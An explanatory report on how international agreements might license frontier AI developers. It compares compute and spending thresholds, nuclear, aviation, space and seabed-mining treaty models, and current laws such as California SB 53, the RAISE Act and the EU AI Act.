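# Licensing AI Developers as Entities under International Agreements

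## What it means to license an AI developer

A developer licence is a public authority's permission for an organisation to develop the most capable AI models. The organisation must get it before starting and keeps it only while it meets continuing conditions. Governments already license banks, airlines and nuclear plant operators in roughly this way. Several researchers and campaign groups want the same for leading AI companies, under an international agreement that would set a common standard for licence conditions across countries. No such agreement was in force in December 2026, so the evidence on how one might work comes from proposals, national AI laws, export controls and licensing in other industries.

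### How a frontier model comes to be made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer, the organisation that trains it or directs its training, needs skilled staff, code, data and a very large amount of computing power. Training starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights using a huge dataset until the network captures general patterns. In post-training, further adjustments fit the model to particular tasks and standards of conduct.

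An AI model's behaviour comes from training and is not written by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. An inspector therefore cannot check a model the way an engineer checks the drawings for a bridge. Regulators have to rely on testing the model and scrutinising the organisation behind it.

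Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2×10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase. Another increase of that size, which Belfield thought possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Few organisations can pay for that. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent capacity or rely on a larger technology company as a partner, so a single model may involve several firms. Belfield expected regulation to concern only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, but conceded that this argument weakens if algorithms improve sharply or if developers learn to spread training across many small sites.

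### What an agreement can regulate

An agreement could apply its rules to chips, sites, training runs, finished models, the uses of those models, or organisations, and each choice can fail in a different way.

Chips are physical and countable. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing capacity outside monitored facilities than that of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6×10^16 operations per second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban on training begins. Anyone small enough to escape monitoring would thus be too slow to break the limit. But the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After two more years at that rate, the same sixteen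 chips could train a model in under three months that would once have taken them two years.

Thresholds for training runs and models drift in the same way. Most proposals still use them because a regulator can know a run's planned compute before the run starts, but may learn the model's abilities only afterwards. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range for a number meant to go into a treaty. One proposal has governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers in the review think regulators may need to revise it every couple of months.

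Others would regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), advocates of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment without burdensome licensing, while advocates of model-based rules want the regulatory burden to fall on developers instead of users. Carnegie sees serious objections to both approaches and notes that use-based rules can be the more onerous.

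An entity-based rule applies because of features of an organisation, such as its spending. The best argument for it is that only an organisation can do much of what regulators want, such as vetting staff and reporting incidents. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals often include requirements for a developer's security and governance as well as for its models. An organisation also persists from one training run to the next, so the regulator does not have to start from nothing each time. The weakness is that a company can split, change its name or pass work to a partner far more easily than anyone can hide a one-gigawatt data centre. In practice the approaches mix. A compute threshold may decide who counts as a covered developer, meaning one that needs a licence, and the licence then imposes duties on the whole organisation.

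### Licences, registers, lists and promises

Under registration, a developer may go ahead once it has told the government who it is and what it plans, while under licensing it must wait for approval. Belfield describes how registration might develop into licensing. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need a regulator's approval for each run, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

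Approval of a single training run is narrower than a developer licence, much as a building permit for one project is narrower than a builder's licence. The licence covers the builder, and the licensing authority (the body, usually national, that grants and supervises licences) can withdraw it for bad conduct on any project. Belfield's plan comes close to licensing organisations in one respect, since only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems or accumulate the chips to do so.

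Licensing bars an organisation from starting work until it has a licence, whereas entity listing leaves it free to operate until a government names it on an official list and restricts dealings with it. Listing therefore suits a government that already knows which organisations it is worried about, but does little about a developer that has escaped notice.

Voluntary commitments have been the most common instrument in AI governance so far. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. A month later OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety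 group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The objection has some merit, because a company that breaks such a promise loses reputation but not legal permission to operate. Governments can also intervene case by case without a licensing law, as the Trump administration did in June 2026 when it effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

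### Treaties bind states

Only states join treaties of this kind, and each must then bind the companies within its reach, as states already do with nuclear operators. The drafts for AI follow this pattern. In the text by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to carry out prohibited training or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) would have states enforce common standards, including rules for AI developers, within their "sphere of effective control".

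The right to withdraw from an agreement also belongs to states, and a licensed company has no vote in the decision. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time with the consent of all the other parties. If a company's government withdraws, the national licence may survive, but the international duty behind it ends. That could happen quickly. For an agreement limiting AI training, Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, partly because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time.

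The international body could oversee either national regulators or the developers themselves, and Belfield contrasts a model of each. In the first, from Robert Trager and colleagues, the body certifies jurisdictions, somewhat as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. It checks that a country's regulation is good enough, and a developer deals with its own national authority. In the second, which resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body monitors firms and facilities, and its own staff might inspect them. Belfield treats the difference as a matter of degree, but a company guarding trade secrets would probably find a visit from international inspectors much harder to accept than an audit of its home regulator.

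### Who has proposed international licensing

ControlAI, a campaign group, has the plainest version. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up into independent national regulators, each with the power to license. It envisages three licences:

- A training licence for developers whose models would exceed 10^25 FLOP. Applicants must present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down.
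- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 operations per second, which is only about a hundred H100s. Holders must track hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval where they add no significant capability.

The training licence takes its requirements from voluntary commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which would become conditions of doing business. Some capabilities, including the ability to improve other AI, would be prohibited even below the compute thresholds. A developer that violated these prohibitions could lose its licences, have its systems deleted and face prosecution. ControlAI outlines a set of similar national regulators but says little about what would happen if one were laxer than the rest.

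Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, address that gap. Under their framework convention, a protocol on AI safety would sort systems into four tiers of risk. Negligible-risk systems need no common rules. For manageable-risk systems, every entity involved in development or use needs a licence, which national authorities may issue but only under global standards. Conditions could include outside safety evaluations and enough cybersecurity to prevent theft of the model's weights. In the next tier, only a joint international laboratory may develop the system, and in the highest tier nobody may until adequate safeguards exist. A private company could therefore comply fully with its licence and still have to hand over or abandon its next model if that model's expected risk put it in a higher tier. Because the licensing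 requirement also covers users, it could, read literally, apply to a great many ordinary businesses.

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would set common standards for national regimes and monitor compliance, and might later approve training runs. A companion agreement would bar states without a certified regime from importing the most advanced chips, which would give even reluctant governments a reason to regulate their developers. Critics of the analogy with the IAEA object that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software. Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of training, which needs conspicuous amounts of equipment and electricity. That seems right for the largest runs, but it is less reassuring once somebody has copied the weights.

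All of these schemes need someone who can tell an acceptable developer or model from an unacceptable one, and the science for that is weak. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The number of licences granted would therefore depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. An honest authority might grant very few if developers must give positive evidence of safety, as some of the proposals in the review demand, but might rarely refuse one if it must prove danger itself.

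### The case for a halt

Scher and colleagues reject licensing because, they argue, nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, including regulators and international standards bodies. If so, a regulator that granted a licence would be vouching for something nobody can check. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would instead ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. By Belfield's figure, training GPT-4 took twenty times the first limit.

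The draft still allows smaller work with permission. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must be reported beforehand with all code and data, and may use only techniques on an approved list. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that it also requires approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Each permit covers one run, and no developer could earn a standing right to work at the frontier, however good its record.

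Supporters of a halt and supporters of licensing disagree mainly about whether a careful organisation can achieve safety with present methods. If it can, a halt gives up large benefits for little in return, but if it cannot, licensing officially approves a gamble. A halt also has to end somehow, and Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed for the paper set specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their proposed halt, including a globally monitored development project. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

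### Where things stood in December 2026

Governments were using stronger language about frontier AI than before, though mostly about testing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of frontier models and a possible international oversight body.

Britain has the most concrete diplomatic plan. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers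 manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The announcement does not mention licensing. The guardrail on independent checks comes closest, since a licence is one way to make such checks compulsory, but for now Burnham is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluations. The institute is cautious about what any check could establish. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports its view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

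Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Belfield instead expected national regimes to come first and harmonisation to follow. Britain may therefore enter the negotiations with a respected testing institute but no licensing system to offer as a model.

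Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs the support of the United States and China. The industry's preferences may not help win China's support. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published plans for regulation in the summer of 2026, and that they agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States. Beijing seems unlikely to let such a body decide which Chinese companies may train a frontier model.

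## How a treaty obligation reaches a company

An AI agreement would bind governments, so it would need a way to impose its duties on the companies that train frontier models. Other industries have tried three arrangements. In nuclear safety, each state licenses its own operators under common standards. In aviation, outsiders also audit whether each state's licensing is adequate. On the international seabed, an international body signs contracts directly with mining companies. No government has yet used any of these arrangements for frontier AI.

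### From the state to the reactor operator

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) makes the state with jurisdiction over a nuclear plant responsible for the plant's safety. Article 4 requires each state that joins to carry out its duties through its own national law. Article 7 requires that law to include safety requirements, a licensing system, a ban on running a plant without a licence, inspections, and enforcement powers up to revoking the licence.

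Article 8 requires the state to have a regulator with enough authority, expertise and money for its job. The state must also keep the regulator's work effectively separate from that of any body that promotes nuclear energy, because officials responsible for getting reactors built may be slow to shut one down. The company first appears in Article 9, which requires the state to ensure that "prime responsibility" for a plant's safety rests with the licence holder, and to take steps to see that the holder meets it.

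The operator therefore answers only to its own government, which punishes it if it breaks national law or the terms of its licence. Prime responsibility means that an operator cannot excuse an accident by saying the regulator approved its plans. The same rule would suit AI because a developer usually knows far more about its model than any official does.

The convention leaves states a lot of discretion. It commits them to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards, so two countries can have quite different rules and both comply. A state that cannot bring an old plant up to standard should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the economic impact when it sets the date. A government could easily use the same argument to delay shutting down a profitable AI developer.

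### Who pays for an accident

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 govern compensation for nuclear accidents. Both channel liability to the "operator", the person or company that the state has designated or recognised as running the installation. Victims do not have to prove negligence or establish whether the reactor's designer or a parts supplier was at fault. In return, the operator's liability is usually capped, though it must hold insurance or other financial security. A later treaty, the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (UK text, 2025), builds on both to increase the money available.

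Channelling liability would give people harmed by AI a single company to sue. But a power station has one operator, whereas a harmful AI product may involve a developer, a cloud provider and another firm that modified the model. A treaty could name the licensed developer, but the cloud provider would then escape liability and lose one good reason to be careful about its customers. A cap on liability would also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because it would pay the same for a catastrophe as for a serious accident.

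### States that license under common standards

National regulators do all the inspecting and punishing under the nuclear convention. Each state reports on how it has carried out its obligations, and the parties meet at least every three years to review the reports. At these meetings, each state presents its report and answers questions from the others (IAEA, 2024). The convention, which its drafters called an "incentive Convention", provides for no international inspectors or penalties, so a lax government risks little more than embarrassment.

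Embarrassment does not always make a state comply with a treaty. Japan had been a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety since the 1990s, and Article 8 requires effective separation between the nuclear regulator and bodies that promote nuclear power. Yet when the Fukushima disaster struck in 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also leaves licensing to states but makes them responsible for more. Under Article VI, a company's activities in space need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, which bears international responsibility for them just as it does for those of its own agencies. A state that licenses a careless satellite operator is therefore responsible even if its rules were reasonable. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep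 private companies out of space, and the United States, which did not.

That should give finance ministries a reason to care about licensing, and an AI treaty could borrow the idea. But the space treaty created no body to check how states license, so other countries may not notice a lax regulator until something goes wrong. The treaty also does not define the "appropriate" state. When a company from one country launches from another, both may qualify, and AI developers who train abroad would raise the same problem.

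### Auditing the state

In aviation, national authorities license airlines and crews, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for those licences and audits how well states apply them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) bases its plan for certifying countries on this system. It reports that after an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to give training on site. Such help suits a government that wants to regulate well but lacks the means.

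Other states can punish a government that does not want to carry out its treaty obligations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if the country does not. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until 2023. The FAA had assessed Mexico's regulator, not its airlines. A well-run airline may therefore suffer for its regulator's failings. This is unfair, but it gives the airline a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

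Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization to certify countries that have written the international standards into law and can reliably enforce them. A state without the expertise to supervise developers itself could ask the organisation to monitor them, but its own government would still impose any penalties. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared international inspections to those of a lift company, which are more convincing than a sign saying that the building's owner has checked the lift.

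If a country lost its certificate, others could refuse its AI products or withhold chips. That threat would be the main reason for countries to comply, so the organisation would not necessarily need a treaty behind it. Trager and colleagues suggest an independent non-profit, somewhat like the one that manages the internet's domain names.

Those who prefer to certify states rather than firms do so partly because international inspectors might learn how a leading developer builds its models and pass that on. Leaving inspection to domestic regulators reduces this risk, but the international auditors would then know least about the most important companies. They would have to judge an American or Chinese regulator largely by its laws, its staff and whatever it chose to disclose.

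The design also depends on the lax state needing other countries' markets more than those countries need its products. Most countries' airlines need the American market far more than American passengers need those airlines. But if the lax state were the United States, withdrawing its certificate would mean persuading other countries to give up some of the best AI models in the world. Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear power or aviation. They also warn that one key state's departure could set off a chain reaction that weakens the agreement.

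### Contracting with the company

Mining on the seabed beyond national waters is the clearest case of an international body dealing with firms directly. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea entrusts these minerals to the International Seabed Authority. A company that wants to explore for them needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from a member state. The Authority had issued 31 of these contracts by July 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

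The Authority can inspect the company's installations and impose fines, and it can end the contract after serious and persistent violations. The company can take the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The nuclear convention gives reactor operators no such right.

The question of what a sponsor owes arose in 2010, when Nauru, a Pacific island state of roughly 10,000 people, worried that it could not afford the bill for an accident by a mining company it had agreed to sponsor. The Authority asked the Chamber for advice. In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the judges explained that treaty rules reach companies, which cannot join the treaty, through states. States fulfil their treaty obligations by using their power over firms of their nationality and under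 their control.

A sponsoring state owes "due diligence", which means that it must pass suitable laws, supervise its company and enforce the rules with some vigilance. It does not guarantee that the company will comply. If the company causes damage, a state that took all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable. If the state fell short, a claimant must still prove that this failure led to the damage.

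If this rule applied to AI, a government that licensed a developer in good faith would owe nothing even if the developer caused a disaster. That makes the rule a weak deterrent, though governments would surely accept it more readily than the terms of the Outer Space Treaty.

Other parts of the opinion would suit AI better. The standard of diligence rises with the risk of the activity and with scientific knowledge, so governments would not have to renegotiate the treaty every time the technology changed. The judges also held that a state must take plausible signs of danger seriously even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. Regulators of frontier AI face roughly this situation.

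### Sponsoring states of convenience

A lax sponsor does less harm here than in the nuclear system, because the Authority can still enforce its own contract. Even so, the ITLOS judges feared that businesses from rich countries would set up companies in poorer ones in the hope of lighter regulation. They warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", echoing the term "flags of convenience" in shipping, and held that a sponsor's general duties are the same for developing countries as for rich ones.

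States that sponsor companies have the same duties but not the same ability to enforce them. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which now belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with another subsidiary sponsored by Tonga (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Neither government seems likely to be able to closely supervise machinery working more than four kilometres down in the middle of the Pacific.

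The attraction may, however, have been access to seabed sites rather than leniency. The treaty sets aside part of the seabed for the Authority and for developing countries, including companies they sponsor and effectively control. A Canadian miner with a Nauruan subsidiary can therefore hope for sites it could not get with Canada's sponsorship. AI developers might likewise choose a country for its cheap electricity or subsidies and also benefit from a weak regulator.

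The treaty's second safeguard is that if a company has the nationality of one state but another state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor it. Whether this stops companies from shopping around for a sponsor depends on what "effectively control" means, which the treaty does not define. The International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control* (2023), a discussion paper by the former British government lawyer Christopher Whomersley, sets out two readings. On the economic reading, control lies where the ultimate owner is based, so Canada would probably have to sponsor NORI as well. On the regulatory reading, control lies with the state that regulates the company, so Nauru's sponsorship is enough.

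Whomersley favours the regulatory reading, mainly because of the 2014 *Virginia G* case. The tribunal accepted that Panama exercised effective control over the ship, since Panama required the right documents and annual safety inspections. The tribunal did not consider the ship's Spanish owners relevant. Whomersley expects judges to treat similar words in the seabed rules the same way.

If any state that regulates a subsidiary automatically counts as controlling it, the safeguard is close to useless against companies shopping around for a state. This reading also fits the text rather badly, because the rule covers control by a state "or its nationals", and private citizens do not regulate companies. Whomersley's own first conclusion is that the test of control should cover practical control of a company as well as the formal legal position, which seems to point towards the owners. The Seabed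 Disputes Chamber would make the final decision in a dispute.

Another weakness is that other states cannot refuse to recognise a sponsorship they consider a sham and can only raise the matter in the Authority's council. By contrast, a standard clause in air services agreements requires each country or its nationals to own and effectively control the airlines it puts forward, and the other country can challenge an airline that fails this test. These agreements mostly leave "effective control" undefined too, but they are stronger because a country with an interest in objecting has the right to do so. An AI treaty could give its members a similar right over each other's licensed developers.

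### Going outside the treaty

A company that dislikes a treaty's rules can also turn to a state that has not joined the treaty. The United States, for example, has never joined the law of the sea convention. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in international waters, and The Metals Company soon announced that it would seek permission through an American subsidiary. A decision was due by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

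The Authority's council responded with an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations. In June 2026 NORI sued to stop the Authority from cancelling its exploration contract, which was due for renewal in July, as Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* (2026) reported. The tribunal's interim orders of 18 July backed the contractors, according to PINA's *ITLOS issues landmark ruling backing Nauru, Tonga Seabed Mining contractors* (2026), but left the main dispute open. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported that the Authority extended the contract that month. The Metals Company thus remained in the international system while it sought American permission to mine outside it.

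This is a discouraging precedent for an AI agreement. The firm needed only a subsidiary in a country willing to license it, and did not have to move its headquarters or give up its existing rights. An international body that contracts directly with firms must also be ready to defend its decisions against them in court, which takes time and money that a new AI agency might not have.

A state that stays out of a treaty still has obligations under other law. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary international law still requires the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental harm before it lets anyone mine. On this view, a state that licenses mining on its own concentrates responsibility on itself. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, looks instead to practical pressure of the kind used against unregulated fishing, such as port controls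 and restrictions on sales.

Wang's approach would probably transfer to AI more easily, because there is hardly any customary law on training dangerous models, whereas seabed lawyers can draw on decades of practice in environmental assessment. To use it, members of an AI agreement would need to control something that outsiders want, such as chips.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The nuclear convention can place responsibility on one state because a power station stands in one place. The operator cannot move the reactor abroad to escape inspection, and inspectors can count and weigh the fuel. The licence is also tied to the plant. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2008)790* (2008) reproduces a European proposal that defined a licence holder as the person or company with overall responsibility for a nuclear installation.

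An AI developer might have its headquarters in one country and rent chips in another from a cloud company based in a third. The country hosting the data centre could inspect the building but would learn little about the developer's staff or safety procedures. The developer's home country could examine those but has no right to send inspectors abroad. If a treaty made only the host country responsible, as the nuclear rule would suggest, a developer could pick a lenient host. If it made only the home country responsible, the developer could open a subsidiary elsewhere, as The Metals Company did.

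It seems better to give both countries duties, and the seabed rule on double sponsorship is a precedent of sorts. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, large data centres would also need licences and could not provide computing power to an unlicensed developer. Belfield would build on a requirement for American companies to report large computing jobs that they run for foreign customers. With both measures, if every country with enough chips took part, a developer could train abroad only where somebody had checked its licence. That is a big condition, but few countries can find several gigawatts of spare electricity at short notice, so developers have fewer places to do the largest training runs than the ease of renting computing power might suggest.

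Belfield argues that fewer companies make AI hardware than make nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This is a good argument for controlling chips and data centres but a weaker one for licensing companies, because a developer can take a finished model abroad and continue there with much less equipment.

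AI negotiators could sensibly adopt the nuclear convention's division of labour between a national law, an independent regulator and a licence holder with prime responsibility. Reviews would have to happen more often than the convention's three-year interval, which suits power stations that run for decades. Developers in a lax state could produce several generations of frontier models in that time.

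## Which organisations would need a licence

A licensing agreement has to define which developers it covers. Dangerous developers will go unlicensed if the definition is too narrow, but if it is too broad, the licensing authority's few experts will have to review companies that pose little risk. Most existing laws start with the training compute of a developer's models, and some add a revenue test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes starting instead with the organisation, particularly its spending on AI research.

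### The trouble with training compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a later amendment also required the compute to cost at least $100 million. No research had found that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP. Most supporters defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. That is acceptable in principle, since laws often use rough measures.

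In the same month, however, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its performance depends partly on inference compute (the computing power used while answering), which a training compute threshold does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Other leading developers soon adopted the same method.

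Training compute is also getting harder to count. When governments first proposed thresholds, pre-training took about 99% of the total. By 2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20%, and many expected its share to grow. Regulators have to decide whether to include compute used to generate artificial training data, repeat part of a run after a crash, or try a technique that did not work. A harder case is when a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train its next model with less compute than the threshold. Regulators could answer these questions, but if two countries in a treaty answered them differently, the same model would be covered in one and not in the other.

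Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, partly defend compute thresholds. Among models of the same type, more training compute usually goes with greater capability. Compute is fairly easy to measure and verify, and a high threshold exempts small developers. Because compute relates directly to hardware, officials could also check a developer's figures against the records of the data centre it used. But Toner and Fist do not expect compute to be enough alone, because strict rules would encourage creative accounting. Similarly, American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many customers respond by splitting large transactions into smaller ones.

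This limited defence holds up against most of the criticism. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better measurable property of models to use. They also expect the most powerful new models to pass any threshold that legislators set today. The threshold would mostly cover the developers it should, but also a growing number of others well behind the frontier.

### Risks that do not come from a model

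Some of the worst things that could go wrong at an AI company would not show up in a test of its models. The company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. A poorly vetted employee might sabotage safety systems. Managers might quietly abolish an internal committee meant to prevent both.

Other risks depend on how a company uses its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model private and uses it to make money on the financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the developer's staff, trading strategy and other software. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for example if one is a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and the other is weak but has that knowledge.

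Rules about models also need to define a new model, because they typically require a developer to disclose information when it releases one. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. Counting every small change as a new model would make the rule unworkable, but a looser definition may miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the need for a definition by making developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models they are training, storing or running. Between reports, a developer would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

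American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, since a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as whole organisations, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. A frontier AI developer seems closer to a bank, since it can change a model that millions of people are already using.

These are good arguments for licensing whole organisations, but much weaker grounds for deciding which ones need a licence. The requirement could still depend on a compute threshold, for example by covering every developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step, although the problems of counting compute would remain.

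### The billion-dollar test

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on covered research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving them broad abilities comparable to a human's. A company that spends billions only on self-driving cars would probably not be covered. The $1 billion threshold is an example, and legislators could choose another figure or count only spending on compute.

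The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators should not have to revise a test based on research spending as often as one based on models. Officials without technical training can also follow a research budget more easily than a new training method. Start-ups would be exempt, and the authority could concentrate on the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan place at the frontier. A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, so such tests usually add together the spending of affiliated companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these attempts to be obvious because there would be so few firms to watch.

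They worry more that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers far below the threshold. By the estimate cited earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would therefore cost about $330 million next year and $110 million the year after, even if chips became no cheaper. The spending test would probably cover the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, but within a year or two others could reach it while spending too little to need a licence.

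Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that society would still need special rules for the leading developers, whose models would pose the newest and least understood risks. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A second set of rules could work if the dangerous developers who trail the frontier were few enough to supervise, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay that low. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close coordination between governments. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

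The reply is reasonable for a national law meant mainly to learn about new risks. It is weaker for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, since a cheap model can do as much harm as an expensive one. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt stricter limits because coordination is lacking, and a treaty could provide some of it.

### Coverage tests in current laws and bills

None of the main laws on frontier AI uses spending alone to decide which developers it covers. California's SB 53 combines compute with revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same thresholds. The EU AI Act's thresholds are lower, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill numbered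 H.R. 9925, includes spending, but only in addition to compute and revenue.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer: has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Large frontier developer: also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | In force since 1 January 2026 |
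| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same tests, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Basic duties from 10^23 FLOP. Full duties from 10^25 FLOP, or if the European AI Office designates the model | In force; duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer: more than 10^26 operations. Large: also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending over 36 months. Both include affiliates | Introduced in July 2026 and referred to two House committees |

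California and New York both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, which removes one of the doubts about post-training, but neither counts the computing power a model uses to answer questions. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the start date of California's law. New York's governor signed the amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

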